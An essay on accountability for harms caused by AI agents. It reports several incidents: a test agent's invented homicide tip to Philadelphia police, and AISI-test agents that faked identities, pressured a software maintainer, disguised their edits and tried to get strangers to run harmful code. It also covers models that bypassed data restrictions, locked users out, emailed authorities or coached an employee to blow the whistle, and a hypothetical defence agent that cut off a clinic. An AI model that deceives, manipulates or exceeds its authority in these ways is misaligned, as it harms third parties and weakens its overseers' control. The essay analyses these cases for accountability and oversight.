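Anthropic had set its commercial model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Late on 18 July 2026, the model came to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect tips about open homicide cases, and filled in the form as a possible witness. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the witness recalls seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page and asks the police to get in touch. The police had no way to reply because the model left the name and contact fields blank.

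Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or "submit anything destructive". These rules didn't forbid sending a form. Whoever wrote them may have been thinking of deleted files, and a short, polite message can seem harmless if one doesn't consider who will read it. A random sample of the web was bound to include forms that real people read, and a careful tester could have blocked the agent from sending any of them, even though nobody could have predicted that it would land on a murder case.

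Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Staff had been reviewing old test records since July, starting with the hacking tests and leaving lower-risk ones until last. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) had reported on the company's wider search for cases as serious as the four break-ins nineteen days before the discovery. Looking for the worst cases first is reasonable, but it means that people affected by lesser ones wait longest to hear about them.

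The delay also gives an agent time to repeat an act. Novaknown cites press reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. If someone at Anthropic had noticed the May application, the other 19 might not have been submitted.

Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026). Anthropic replied that it had told the police as soon as its technical review was complete. Novaknown objects that Anthropic already knew enough on 28 September to shut the test down that day.

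The objection is a good one, but stopping a test and explaining it require different amounts of evidence. A company can reasonably take nine days to work out why a model did something. It needs far less time to send the police the text of the tip, the date and a request to ignore it. The duty to tell people therefore comes before the duty to explain, and Anthropic seems to have delayed telling them until it had an explanation.

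The victim's family arguably had a claim to know as well, and so would any innocent person the tip had helped make a suspect. Anthropic was badly placed to approach either. The police knew the case and could judge whether a call would help or only cause distress, but Anthropic had to tell them first.

### What Anthropic explained

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers four kinds of behaviour, including running commands on a server through a software flaw and bypassing a token or fee that protected data. It attributes most of them to "persistence", which Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes as working around a restriction instead of stopping when a task cannot be completed as given. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make this less likely.

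Persistence is a good explanation for the gated data but a poor one for the tip, because no restriction stood in the model's way and it did roughly what it was instructed to do, which was to make up a task and perform it. Anthropic's other remark, that Claude appears to have been producing example content, is more convincing. It also suggests that the people who designed the test bear some responsibility, because they had asked for example content and connected the model to forms that real people read.

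In a related test, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms but stop before the final step. Several times, Claude submitted them anyway because it expected another confirmation page. The instruction was clear, but the model misjudged the website. A developer can try to train the model not to make that mistake, but could also have prevented the submissions by giving the agent a browser that cannot submit anything.

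In response, Anthropic ended the test, added a further check for future ones and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension matters most, because the tool Anthropic had built after the summer's break-ins would probably have let the tip through. That tool blocks an agent when it tries to escape a test or gets online unexpectedly, but Haiku 4.5 didn't try to escape and was supposed to be online.

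Anthropic describes the real-world impact of all these cases as minimal. The police do not dispute that the tip did little harm, but they say their own safeguards limited the harm. They also say the limited harm doesn't make it less serious for an AI system to pose as somebody with knowledge of a killing. Both can be true, because Anthropic is describing what happened and the police are describing what Anthropic risked. But the police may be giving themselves too much credit, because a spam filter caught the notification email and no person ever reviewed the tip. Nothing suggests that the filter recognised the tip as false, and a nervous witness might also leave the contact fields blank.

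### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a more serious incident in the same month and dealt with it much faster. It had given agents hacking challenges on simulated networks, with the developers' misuse filters switched off and open internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

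One Mythos 5 agent carried out most of these acts while trying to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent strangers messages and files to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. The maintainer rejected the change, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledges that it was sometimes only narrowly avoided.

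| | Philadelphia tip | AISI test |
|---|---|---|
| When the agents acted | 18 July | 25–28 July |
| When the operator found out | 28 September | 28 July |
| When it told those affected | 7 October | GitHub by 4 August, then users with GitHub's help |
| When it explained publicly | 9 October | 4 August |
| What it put right | Ended the test, added a check, suspended internet access for internal evaluations | Stopped the tests, removed what the agents had left on GitHub |

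AISI caught the agents because one of them sent data through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, which set off a general security alarm. Staff stopped every run within an hour, but the agents had already been active for up to three days. AISI concedes that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It had long considered open internet access an acceptable risk, and it says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. An agent that deceived people without using Tor might have gone unnoticed for longer.

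The clean-up was urgent because what the agents had left behind could still do harm. One agent had publicly offered to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge and posted instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. Removing the accounts and the code protected people who had never heard of the test, which an apology to the maintainer would not have done.

### What the operator and the developers could each explain

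AISI held the test records and controlled the network, so it was the only party that could detect the acts and warn the victims. It was also the right party to explain the set-up, which it did in some detail. It admitted that mistakes in some of the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the task. But agents also went beyond the task in runs where they had everything they needed, so the mistakes only partly explain this behaviour.

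AISI cannot say why Mythos 5 responds to a hard problem by inventing people. Anthropic has the training records and might be able to. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, Anthropic confirmed that its agent was behind the fake identities and said it was investigating with AISI. On 9 September, six weeks after the alarm, Anthropic was still only planning to assess those records. By then, the maintainer had received an account from the operator and a promise from the developer. The delay is long but perhaps forgivable, since Anthropic was investigating four break-ins of its own.

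The accounts also differ on what the agents had been told they could do. AISI says nobody specifically told the agent to stay off the open internet or to avoid manipulating people. OpenAI told reporters that its model's two actions involved using the internet in ways the test's instructions prohibited. OpenAI's account is easier to believe because it is less flattering to OpenAI. The two statements may refer to different instructions. The difference matters because the developer should explain why an agent ignored a clear prohibition, while the operator has to explain why an agent never received one.

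AISI offers the partial excuse that such instructions had not seemed necessary for models trained to behave well. A private customer could perhaps say that, but the excuse is weaker for an institute whose job is to find out whether models behave well without being told to.

As a government body, AISI owes an explanation to the public as well as to the people its agents approached. Its prompt and fairly frank report does much to prevent the public accountability gap that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe. But AISI was reporting on itself, and it had not yet settled the scope of an outside review by METR. Parts of the report are also generous to AISI, such as the description of the incident as occurring in a "controlled evaluation". The maintainer was not taking part in any evaluation, and AISI did not control what reached them.

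### When the agent reports a crime on its own judgement

The model that sent the Philadelphia tip had no crime to report, but other models have contacted the authorities because they found what looked like real wrongdoing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes tests in which the model came across evidence of serious misconduct by fictional users, such as faked safety data from a drug trial. When it had the tools to act and instructions to take initiative, it often locked users out of their systems or emailed journalists and the police. Anthropic warned that a model with incomplete or misleading information could get this wrong.

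Suppose the bookkeeper from the payroll case uses an agent to check her accounts. It notices that she has been moving clients' money into an account in her own name and reports her to the police. In fact, the clients had asked her to hold the money there for a month, and their letter is in a drawer the agent can't open. If a human employee made the same mistake in good faith, most people would be lenient, because the employee meant to protect the clients and a good motive is evidence about the person we would otherwise blame.

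It is much less clear that the agent's motive can excuse anyone. On Erskine's view, the agent can't bear blame, so there is nothing to excuse it from. The developer and deployer may have had no motive concerning the bookkeeper. They released or installed a system that tends to report people, and whether that was careful depends on how often its reports are wrong.

An agent that reports suspected crimes could be wrong very often, even if it judges each case rather well. Suppose such agents check the books of 100,000 firms, 100 of which are stealing from clients. If the agents report 90% of the thieves and 1% of the honest firms, they will report 90 thieves and 999 honest firms.

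- Correct reports: 0.90 × 100 = 90
- False reports: 0.01 × 99,900 = 999

More than nine in ten reports would then accuse somebody innocent. A single employee who misjudges an employer does not make false accusations on this scale. A developer who knew these figures and released the agent anyway could not use good intentions as a defence.

Now suppose the letter in the drawer doesn't exist and the bookkeeper is a thief. She has little standing to complain about being caught, and her clients are better off. But the agent had the same evidence as before, and the developer and deployer had taken the same precautions. If letting the agent contact the police was careless in the first case, it was equally careless in this one. There is less to answer for because no innocent person was harmed, but a correct report doesn't show that anyone chose well. Even the guilty bookkeeper can fairly ask what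 evidence led to the report and who authorised a program to send it.

One argument for such reports is that staying silent can also harm people. If faked trial data hides a dangerous side effect, patients may die while the agent files the paperwork as instructed. This is a serious objection to an agent that does nothing, but a weaker one to an agent that takes the evidence to a person with authority to act. An internal warning also makes responsibility easier to assign, because a manager who has read it can no longer claim not to have known.

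The hard case is a manager who reads the warning and ignores it. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes simulations in which Claude found that a new Anthropic model appeared to have failed a safety test, and a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed Claude's concerns. Claude kept raising the alarm and coached an employee on how to blow the whistle. Anthropic called this clearly misaligned and lists coaching a human proxy among the failures that developers should learn to measure and prevent.

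Anthropic has an obvious interest in models that don't expose it, so its verdict deserves some suspicion. The coaching also has an advantage over an email from the agent straight to the police, because it leaves the final decision to a human being, who can check the evidence, answer questions about it and bear responsibility for a false accusation. But an employee who acts on an agent's coaching may have seen only the evidence the agent selected. She would then resemble Sparrow's pilot, who makes the final decision based on what a display shows. Until people can check an agent's judgement much better than they can now, it seems safer to have the agent report to several people inside an organisation, including someone the chief executive can't overrule.

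### The second harm

A person wrongly reported by an agent might find out who built it, who installed it and what each of them did wrong, and still feel that something is missing. On one view, this is a second harm that victims of AI can suffer, because they cannot make sense of who wronged them or how. It can occur even without a responsibility gap. Some people may be plainly to blame, but the victim doesn't know of them or has no familiar way to connect what they did with what happened.

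The idea resembles what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls hermeneutical injustice. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), she uses the term for cases where people lack the shared concepts they need to understand their own experience. One of her examples is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept molesting her. The term "sexual harassment" was not yet in use, so when Wood applied for unemployment benefit she could only give personal reasons for leaving, and officials turned her down. The professor was to blame, so there was no responsibility gap, but Wood suffered a further harm because she had no accepted name for what he had done.

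The Philadelphia case gives this view only limited support. The tip sat unread for 81 days, so it could not have confused anyone during that time. When the police learned of it, they also learned which company was behind it, and though they were angry, they did not seem confused about whom to blame.

They could not easily say what kind of wrong it was. When a person sends the police a false sighting, we call it a lie, or perhaps a cruel joke. Here the model may not have intended to deceive anyone, and Anthropic's staff did not know the message existed. The term "example content" would sound odd to a grieving family, and it doesn't tell them whether anyone lied to the police about their relative's death. "Negligence" describes what Anthropic's staff may have done, but it leaves out the invented witness, which is likely to be the part that upsets the family.

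The second harm would be much clearer if the spam filter had let the tip through. Suppose a detective had questioned a man who lived on that street, and his neighbours had heard about it. He would have spent weeks wondering which of them had accused him, with no way to confront the witness and no reason to suspect a software test on the other side of the country. Most of this harm would have come from not knowing the source of the accusation, and Anthropic could have ended that part with a phone call on 28 September.

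The maintainer in the British case came closer to this position, having dealt with what looked like several people who wanted the same change approved. Learning that they were all one program in a government test would explain the episode, but might also make the maintainer warier of the next stranger who offers to help. Even a prompt explanation from the right organisation cannot fully repair that loss of trust.

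## A network defence agent that cuts off a clinic

The agents in the 2026 incidents did things the people in charge of them did not want. A defence agent can also hurt people while doing its job, as in the following hypothetical case.

A hosting company rents servers to several thousand organisations and uses an AI agent to protect them. One customer, a clinic, keeps its patients' medication records on a rented server. Criminals hijack that server and use it to attack other customers' machines. The agent could block the server's connections to those machines, which would probably be enough, or it could disable the server. It disables the server within four seconds, and the attack stops. For the next three hours the clinic's staff can't open any records, and a doctor gives a patient an antibiotic she is allergic to. The patient ends up in intensive care.

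The developer trained the agent and sells it, and the hosting company is the deployer. The operator is an outside monitoring firm, which has two analysts on shift to watch the agent. Neither analyst noticed the shutdown until the clinic phoned.

The criminals are to blame for the attack, and anyone who hijacks a clinic's server can foresee that somebody may switch it off. But their guilt doesn't excuse everyone else, just as a bank robber's guilt doesn't excuse a guard who fires into a crowd. The patient can still ask who chose or allowed the more harmful of two ways to stop the attack.

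### What defence agents may do today

In *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (June 2023), Lohn, Knack and colleagues found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use and expected the technology to take years. Most AI in the field detected intrusions and left the response to people.

Security companies now sell products that respond to attacks as well as detect them. Microsoft offers small businesses software that contains a device and its user accounts as soon as it detects a human attacker. In a preview feature for larger customers, the software can isolate a device from most of the network when it detects with high confidence that an attacker is using the device as a foothold. The isolation expires after a time, and staff can lift it once they have investigated. In July 2026 Blackpoint Cyber released an agent that acts on its own against threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts, according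 to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026).

The clinic's agent has more freedom than most of these products. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) distinguishes systems that carry out a prepared response quickly from systems that choose among several responses without asking anyone. It describes the fully autonomous kind as largely conceptual or at an early stage. In an electricity substation, for example, automated defences can typically block or reroute network traffic, but they need a person's authorisation to change the equipment that protects the grid.

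Official advice allows agents less autonomy than the products offer. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with its counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends using agents only for low-risk tasks. It says a person should approve any high-impact action beforehand, and that people, not the agent, should decide which actions are high-impact. For network defence, the agency's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) recommends limiting autonomous actions to narrow, preapproved and reversible ones. After the Hugging Face break-in, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated that organisations should set approval points and give agents more autonomy only as they gain confidence in them.

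The hosting company might claim that it met the test of reversibility because anyone could switch the server back on, but nobody could reverse the allergic reaction. A deployer therefore has to ask whether it can undo an action's effects on people, which requires knowing what each server is for. The advice isn't binding, so in practice an agent may do whatever its developer makes possible and its deployer permits, within the law.

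Agents may also be poorly prepared for this kind of judgement. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers train most defence agents by trial and error in simulated networks that assume complete information about the network's state. Defenders of real networks have partial and often delayed information. An agent trained this way could correctly recognise an attack but fail to detect that a clinic was at the other end of the connection.

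### Two analysts and 2,000 actions an hour

On paper, the two analysts were on the loop, because they could interrupt the agent. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions an hour across all the hosting company's customers, most of them trivial. If the analysts divide the list evenly and never look away, the time they have for each action is

2 analysts × 3,600 seconds ÷ 2,000 actions = 3.6 seconds.

That is enough to read the title of an alert. Finding out whose server it is and whether a milder response would do might take two minutes. At that pace the analysts could check 60 actions an hour, or 3% of them, and the company would need 67 analysts on every shift to check them all. Even then, the agent disabled the server in only four seconds, so an analyst looking at the right line would have seen the action when it was almost complete.

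A stop button gives people control only over acts they learn about in time, so the analysts did not meet the control condition for the shutdown. They had some control over how long it lasted, though. If the clinic phoned after ten minutes and the analysts left the call unanswered for the rest of the afternoon, they would be partly to blame for what happened in that time.

People also watch less carefully when they have a machine to rely on. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges during a simulated flight. Some had an automated aid that announced most events but missed a few. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of the events it missed, compared with 59% for students who had it, although both groups could see the same accurate gauges. The participants were students, not trained analysts,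 but the result suggests that giving analysts more time would not fully restore their control.

Yazdinejad and colleagues call the underlying problem a governance latency gap, where safe operation requires action faster than people can judge or authorise it. A power grid may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds, while official procedures take minutes or longer. They conclude that people have to exercise control earlier, when designing the system and setting its limits.

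This is true of some actions, but cutting off the clinic's server didn't have to be one of them. Suppose 1% of the agent's actions could seriously harm somebody. If the agent had to ask before taking those, the analysts would receive 20 requests an hour and have six minutes for each. While it waited for an answer, the agent could have blocked the server's connections to other customers, which would have contained the attack and left the clinic with access to its records. The hosting company decided what the agent could do without asking, so it had the control that the analysts lacked. If the product had no setting for approvals, the developer shares the responsibility.

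### The moral crumple zone

After the patient's injury, the developer and the hosting company might point out that two people were supervising the agent. The monitoring firm's contract may even say that its staff review every action. This would make the analysts what Elish calls a moral crumple zone in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She points out that a car's crumple zone protects the people inside, while a moral one protects the technological system and the organisations behind it at the expense of the nearest person.

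One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the plane. Elish argues that accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' mistakes and gave too little weight to the automation, which had left them with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in an emergency.

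Someone in a crumple zone may still be partly to blame. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she walked a bicycle across the road. Investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television programme on her phone, and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving. Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not the company, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. It was fair to blame her for not watching the road, but Elish's idea draws attention to the fact that she faced a criminal charge while the people who had designed her job did not. The two analysts have a better excuse than Vasquez, because they could have watched closely and still missed the shutdown.

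Official advice can create a crumple zone by accident. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance on cyber defence recommends that accountability for outcomes "should remain with the human cyber defender". The agency wrote it for chief information security officers and other senior security leaders, whom it counts as cyber defenders, but a hosting company could read the phrase as meaning whoever is on shift. Holding the senior leaders accountable makes much more sense, because they can change an agent's permissions or hire more analysts.

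Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, proposes that companies record these decisions in a table. For each kind of security work, the table lists how much autonomy the agent has, who answers for it, and when the permission expires. If the hosting company had filled in a row for disabling customers' servers, somebody would have had to think about which customers could not manage without theirs. But the table helps only if the person it names can withdraw the permission. If the company names an analyst who lacks that power, the analyst will be blamed for actions they could not prevent.

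### Meaningful human control

A company could avoid scapegoating its analysts by admitting that nobody supervises the agent's individual actions. It would then have to show that people control the agent in some other way. In debates about autonomous weapons, governments and campaigners often call for "meaningful human control". Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven define this phrase more precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). On their account, a system can be under such control even if nobody approves or watches its actions, provided it passes two tests.

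The tracking test requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The tracing test requires at least one of those people to understand what the system can do and how it might affect others, and to recognise that they may be responsible for what it does. This is stricter than the tracing that links the Hugging Face break-in to OpenAI's restart. That kind of tracing requires only an earlier choice whose risks somebody should have known.

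The agent that cut off the clinic fails the tracking test. The hosting company had good reason both to stop the attack and to keep medical records available, but the agent responded only to the first reason. It would have done the same thing if the server had held only an abandoned blog. The fix may be as simple as labelling the server as a clinic's and adding a rule for how to handle servers with that label.

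The test is less useful when people's reasons conflict. The clinic wants its server to stay on even while criminals are using it, and the customers under attack want it off. An agent could also respond perfectly to the hosting company's reasons, such as keeping its largest customers happy, and still treat patients terribly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven rule this out by requiring the system to respond to the relevant *moral* reasons. But then somebody has to decide which reasons should prevail before anyone can tell whether the agent passes.

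The tracing test fails because no single person understood enough to see the danger. The developer's engineers knew how the agent tended to choose its responses, but had never heard of the clinic. The hosting company's head of security could have looked up what the clinic did, but did not know that the agent would pick a shutdown over a milder measure. The analysts knew little beyond the fact that they were supposed to be responsible.

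This failure is not an excuse, since the head of security could have asked the developer how the agent chooses its actions. A company could also pass the test too easily by sending her on a two-day course and having her sign a form accepting responsibility. She would then understand the agent in general, but perhaps not well enough to expect this shutdown.

Both tests assess the people and machines together, so a failure doesn't show which of the three parties should have prevented it. That depends on who could have supplied what was missing. Only the hosting company could label its customers' servers, while the developer was best placed to build an agent that looks for a label and acts on it.

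### Fewer victims without redress

Suppose the hosting company adds the labels and trains its staff, and the agent still occasionally cuts off access to a patient's records. It may still be safer than human defenders, who would be slower to stop attacks. To use invented numbers, ten patients a year might be seriously harmed with human defenders and four with the agent. But when people run the defence, an injured patient can often find someone who made a mistake and has to answer for it, and there may be no such person when the agent runs it.

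The philosopher Linda Eggert argues that this trade-off is harder than the responsibility gap itself. Eggert writes about self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, but the argument applies equally well here. Eggert argues that a gap in moral responsibility need not leave victims without compensation, because a duty to pay can have other grounds, such as having caused the harm or having benefited from the system that caused it. This is a reply to the common assumption that a machine may be allowed to make harmful decisions only if someone can be accountable for them afterwards.

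Eggert still thinks the lack of a responsible person counts to some extent against using the machine, because it is better for a wrongdoer to make amends than for someone to pay merely because they can afford to. But it would be perverse to choose ten injuries over four so that the ten victims had someone to blame. We put wrongs right because people's rights matter, and for the same reason preventing the wrongs matters even more. Eggert leaves open how much weight redress should have and suggests that it varies by case.

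The four patients whom the agent harms would include some who were not among the original ten. The woman with the allergy might have been safe with human defenders, who would be unlikely to disable a clinic's server within four seconds. Telling her that six fewer people were hurt that year does not explain why she should be one of the four, and she does not seem merely unlucky, like someone struck by lightning. Eggert thinks that people harmed by autonomous systems have usually had their rights violated, but finds this difficult to explain because violating a right normally means breaching a duty, and a machine has no duties.

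The hosting company can rely on this trade-off only if it had to choose. If the agent had blocked the server's connections and asked an analyst before doing more, most of the benefit would have remained, and a person would have made the decision that hurt the patient. The choice is unavoidable only when even a short wait for approval would lead to deaths, or when the milder measure would not contain the attack. A company that defends its agent by citing the injuries it prevented should have to show that it first looked for a milder measure that left further action to a person. It would also need evidence for its figures, and nobody can directly observe what human defenders would have done.

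### How people assign blame and how they delegate

Some experiments suggest that the public would blame the agent too little. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked participants about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. A human and a machine shared control, with one driving and the other able to override. In some versions, the driver was doing the right thing until the other wrongly took over. Participants then mostly blamed the one that had taken over, whether human or machine. In other versions, the driver made a mistake and the other failed to correct it. Participants blamed the machine less when both were at fault in this way.

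The clinic's case resembles the second kind, because the agent made a poor choice and the analysts failed to correct it. If people judge it the same way, they will blame the agent less because humans might have stepped in. The researchers worry that juries would let manufacturers off too lightly for this reason. The comparison isn't exact, since participants read short stories about cars, and the analysts had so little time that their silence hardly counts as a mistake. A jury might not realise that unless someone showed it the 3.6-second calculation.

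Delegating to a machine can also make people less honest when they instruct it. Nils Köbis and colleagues report 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). In the main task, participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could make money by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Among those who wrote explicit rules for what a machine should report after each roll, about three quarters were honest. Among those who instead gave the machine a goal, ranging from maximising accuracy to maximising profit, only 12% to 16% asked for complete honesty.

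One explanation is that a vague goal lets people profit from a lie without telling it themselves or explicitly asking for it. Similarly, a manager at the hosting company could tell the agent to keep attacks from spreading at all costs and may never think about a clinic's patients. Having to write "if a clinic's server attacks others, disable it" would probably make the manager think about them, even though the result can be the same. The studies measured cheating for small sums of money, so they don't show that managers would accept injuries as readily. But they do give a reason to make deployers write explicit rules for harmful actions, and a written rule also shows later who decided what.

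### A server in another country

Suppose the hijacked server was receiving commands from a machine in another country, and the agent disabled that machine too. The foreign machine turns out to belong to a hospital whose network the same criminals had taken over. The hospital's government complains to the hosting company's government, which has never heard of the agent.

A state is responsible under international law for an act that is attributable to it and breaches an obligation it owes to another state. The rules of attribution come mainly from articles that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body, completed in 2001. Samuli Haataja applies them to software in a chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021). Whether an agent's act is attributable to a state depends mostly on who was using the agent.

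| Who uses the agent | Is the strike an act of the state? |
|---|---|
| A state body, such as the army or a police force | Yes, even if its staff disobey orders, provided they act in an official capacity |
| A company that the law empowers to carry out a government function | Yes, when it acts in that role, even if it exceeds its powers |
| A company acting on a state's instructions, or under its effective control | Yes, if the strike was incidental to the job it was doing for the state |
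| A company acting for itself | No, unless the state later adopts the strike as its own |

The hosting company was protecting its own business, so it belongs in the last row. It would belong in the second row if the state had given it legal authority to defend government networks. Haataja discusses a company that is permitted only passive defence but hacks back at an attacker. The state is responsible for the hack-back because the company carried it out in the course of defending the government's systems.

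Haataja finds that an agent's autonomy makes little difference to state responsibility. Responsibility depends on whether the people using the agent acted with the state's apparent authority, regardless of whether the agent stayed within its instructions. A tribunal reasoned similarly in 1929, after Mexican officers tried to extort money from Jean-Baptiste Caire, a Frenchman who ran a boarding house in Mexico City, and then killed him. It held Mexico responsible, whatever the officers' orders had been, because they had worn uniforms and used their barracks.

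The injured state also does not usually have to prove that any official intended the harm. Under the commission's articles, intention matters only when the particular obligation requires it. A state whose own army ran the agent therefore cannot use the excuse that nobody chose the target, though the same excuse makes it hard to blame individuals. Yazdinejad and colleagues seem to overlook this when they write that attribution depends on identifiable human intent. Their point that private companies will run most defence agents is stronger, because the law often does not attribute a private company's actions to the state.

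Even a state whose army ran the agent might not be responsible, because the strike must also breach one of the state's obligations under international law. Governments and lawyers disagree about whether disabling a computer abroad violates the other country's sovereignty if it causes no physical damage. The injured state also has to find out whose agent it was. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) warns that this is becoming harder, because thousands of agents may act for one person or company with nothing to show whom they work for.

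Even if the strike is not an act of the state, the state may have breached its own duty of due diligence. The leading case is Corfu Channel, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1949. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors. The court did not establish who had laid the mines, but it concluded that Albania must have known about them and had failed to warn the ships. It held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

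The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by a group of legal experts, applies this duty to cyberspace. In their view, a state that knows, or should know, of a seriously harmful operation from its territory must do what is feasible to stop it. They did not think the duty required states to monitor every private network. Some governments doubt that the duty binds them in cyberspace.

A duty that depends on knowledge will usually arise too late to prevent a strike that takes four seconds. No official could have stopped the agent, and it would be unreasonable to expect the government to know the settings of every defence agent in the country. That changes once the hospital's government complains. If the foreign machine is still out of action and the hosting company can restore it, the government has to do what it reasonably can to make the company do so. If the company's agent strikes abroad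 again a month later, the government can no longer claim that it did not know. Only the hospital's government can bring a claim under these rules, however, so the hospital's patients depend on its willingness to do so.

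## The American hacking law and an intrusion nobody ordered

International law leaves the hospital's patients dependent on their government, but national law lets prosecutors charge whoever broke in and lets victims sue for their losses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face are all American, so the first law to consider is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 and prosecutors normally use against human hackers.

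### What the Act requires

Four offences in the Act's current text (U.S. Code, *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*) could plausibly cover an agent that breaks into a stranger's server. Quotations in the table are from the Act.

| Offence | State of mind about getting in | State of mind about the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Taking information | "intentionally accesses" | No damage required |
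| Damaging a computer by sending it code or a command | "knowingly causes the transmission" | "intentionally causes damage" |
| Recklessly damaging a computer | "intentionally accesses" | "recklessly causes damage" |
| Causing damage and loss | "intentionally accesses" | None required |

Damage includes making a system unavailable, so two days without a payroll server would count. Both companies and individuals can commit these offences. A first offence of recklessly causing damage can bring five years in prison if, for example, it costs the victims at least $5,000 within a year or disrupts a patient's treatment.

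The reckless-damage offence requires intentional access and reckless damage. Being reckless means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. Even if the retailer in the payroll case was reckless about the damage, nobody there intended the agent to log in to the bookkeeping firm's server. The offence of causing damage and loss also requires intentional access, though it requires no fault about the damage. The offence of sending code doesn't mention access, but it requires the damage to be intentional.

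A prosecutor could reply that the engineer did intend some access, since she started a program whose job was to get into computers. But the computers she meant it to get into belonged to the retailer, which had authorised the test. The Senate committee that reported on the 1986 law also explained that an intentional result has to be the person's "conscious objective". Getting into the bookkeeper's server was not the engineer's objective, and getting into Hugging Face was not OpenAI's.

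### Treating the agent's intention as the company's

Lawyers disagree about whether this frees the companies from criminal liability. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, an Associated Press article (Tucker, 2026), quotes former prosecutors on both sides. Michael Zweiback, who led the cybercrime section of the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, says the Justice Department has statutes it can use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". If an agent escapes and does substantial damage elsewhere, prosecutors would have to decide whether to make an example of the company.

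Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, thinks it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies were trying to hack anyone. Even if an agent can intend something, he expects that intent to be hard to attribute to its maker. Sid Mody, another former cybercrime prosecutor, says the law could go "a bunch of different ways".

According to Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) in *AI Gone Rogue*, a prosecutor could argue that a company recklessly disregards a known risk when it turns off a powerful model's safeguards, tells the model to exploit software flaws and leaves it some connection to the internet. They cite two precedents. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction. In 2021 another court let a claim proceed against Porsche over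 a remote software update that had allegedly damaged a car's system.

These cases show that a company can't escape liability just because its program acted without step-by-step orders or did more damage than anyone wanted. But Morris wrote his program to get into other people's computers, and Porsche meant to send its update to the car. Neither court had to decide how the law applies when the access itself was unintended, which is the question the 2026 intrusions raise.

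Anthropic's case comes a little closer, because Anthropic did want Claude to break into a fictional company. Claude instead attacked a real one with nearly the same name. Criminal law sometimes transfers an intention from one victim to another, so someone who shoots at one person and kills another is still a murderer. This works because shooting the intended victim would also have been a crime. Breaking into a practice machine with its owner's permission is legal, so there is no criminal intention to transfer.

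A company normally acquires a guilty mind through its staff. American courts hold it criminally responsible for what employees do in the course of their jobs if they act at least partly for its benefit. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let a jury add together what different employees knew. This could matter for OpenAI, where one team had seen the message board and other people decided to restart the tests. But combining what employees knew about alerts and message boards would not establish an aim of entering Hugging Face's servers. A court also can't simply use the agent's own aims, because, as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* points out, the law currently treats AI as software or property, without the capacity for a guilty mind.

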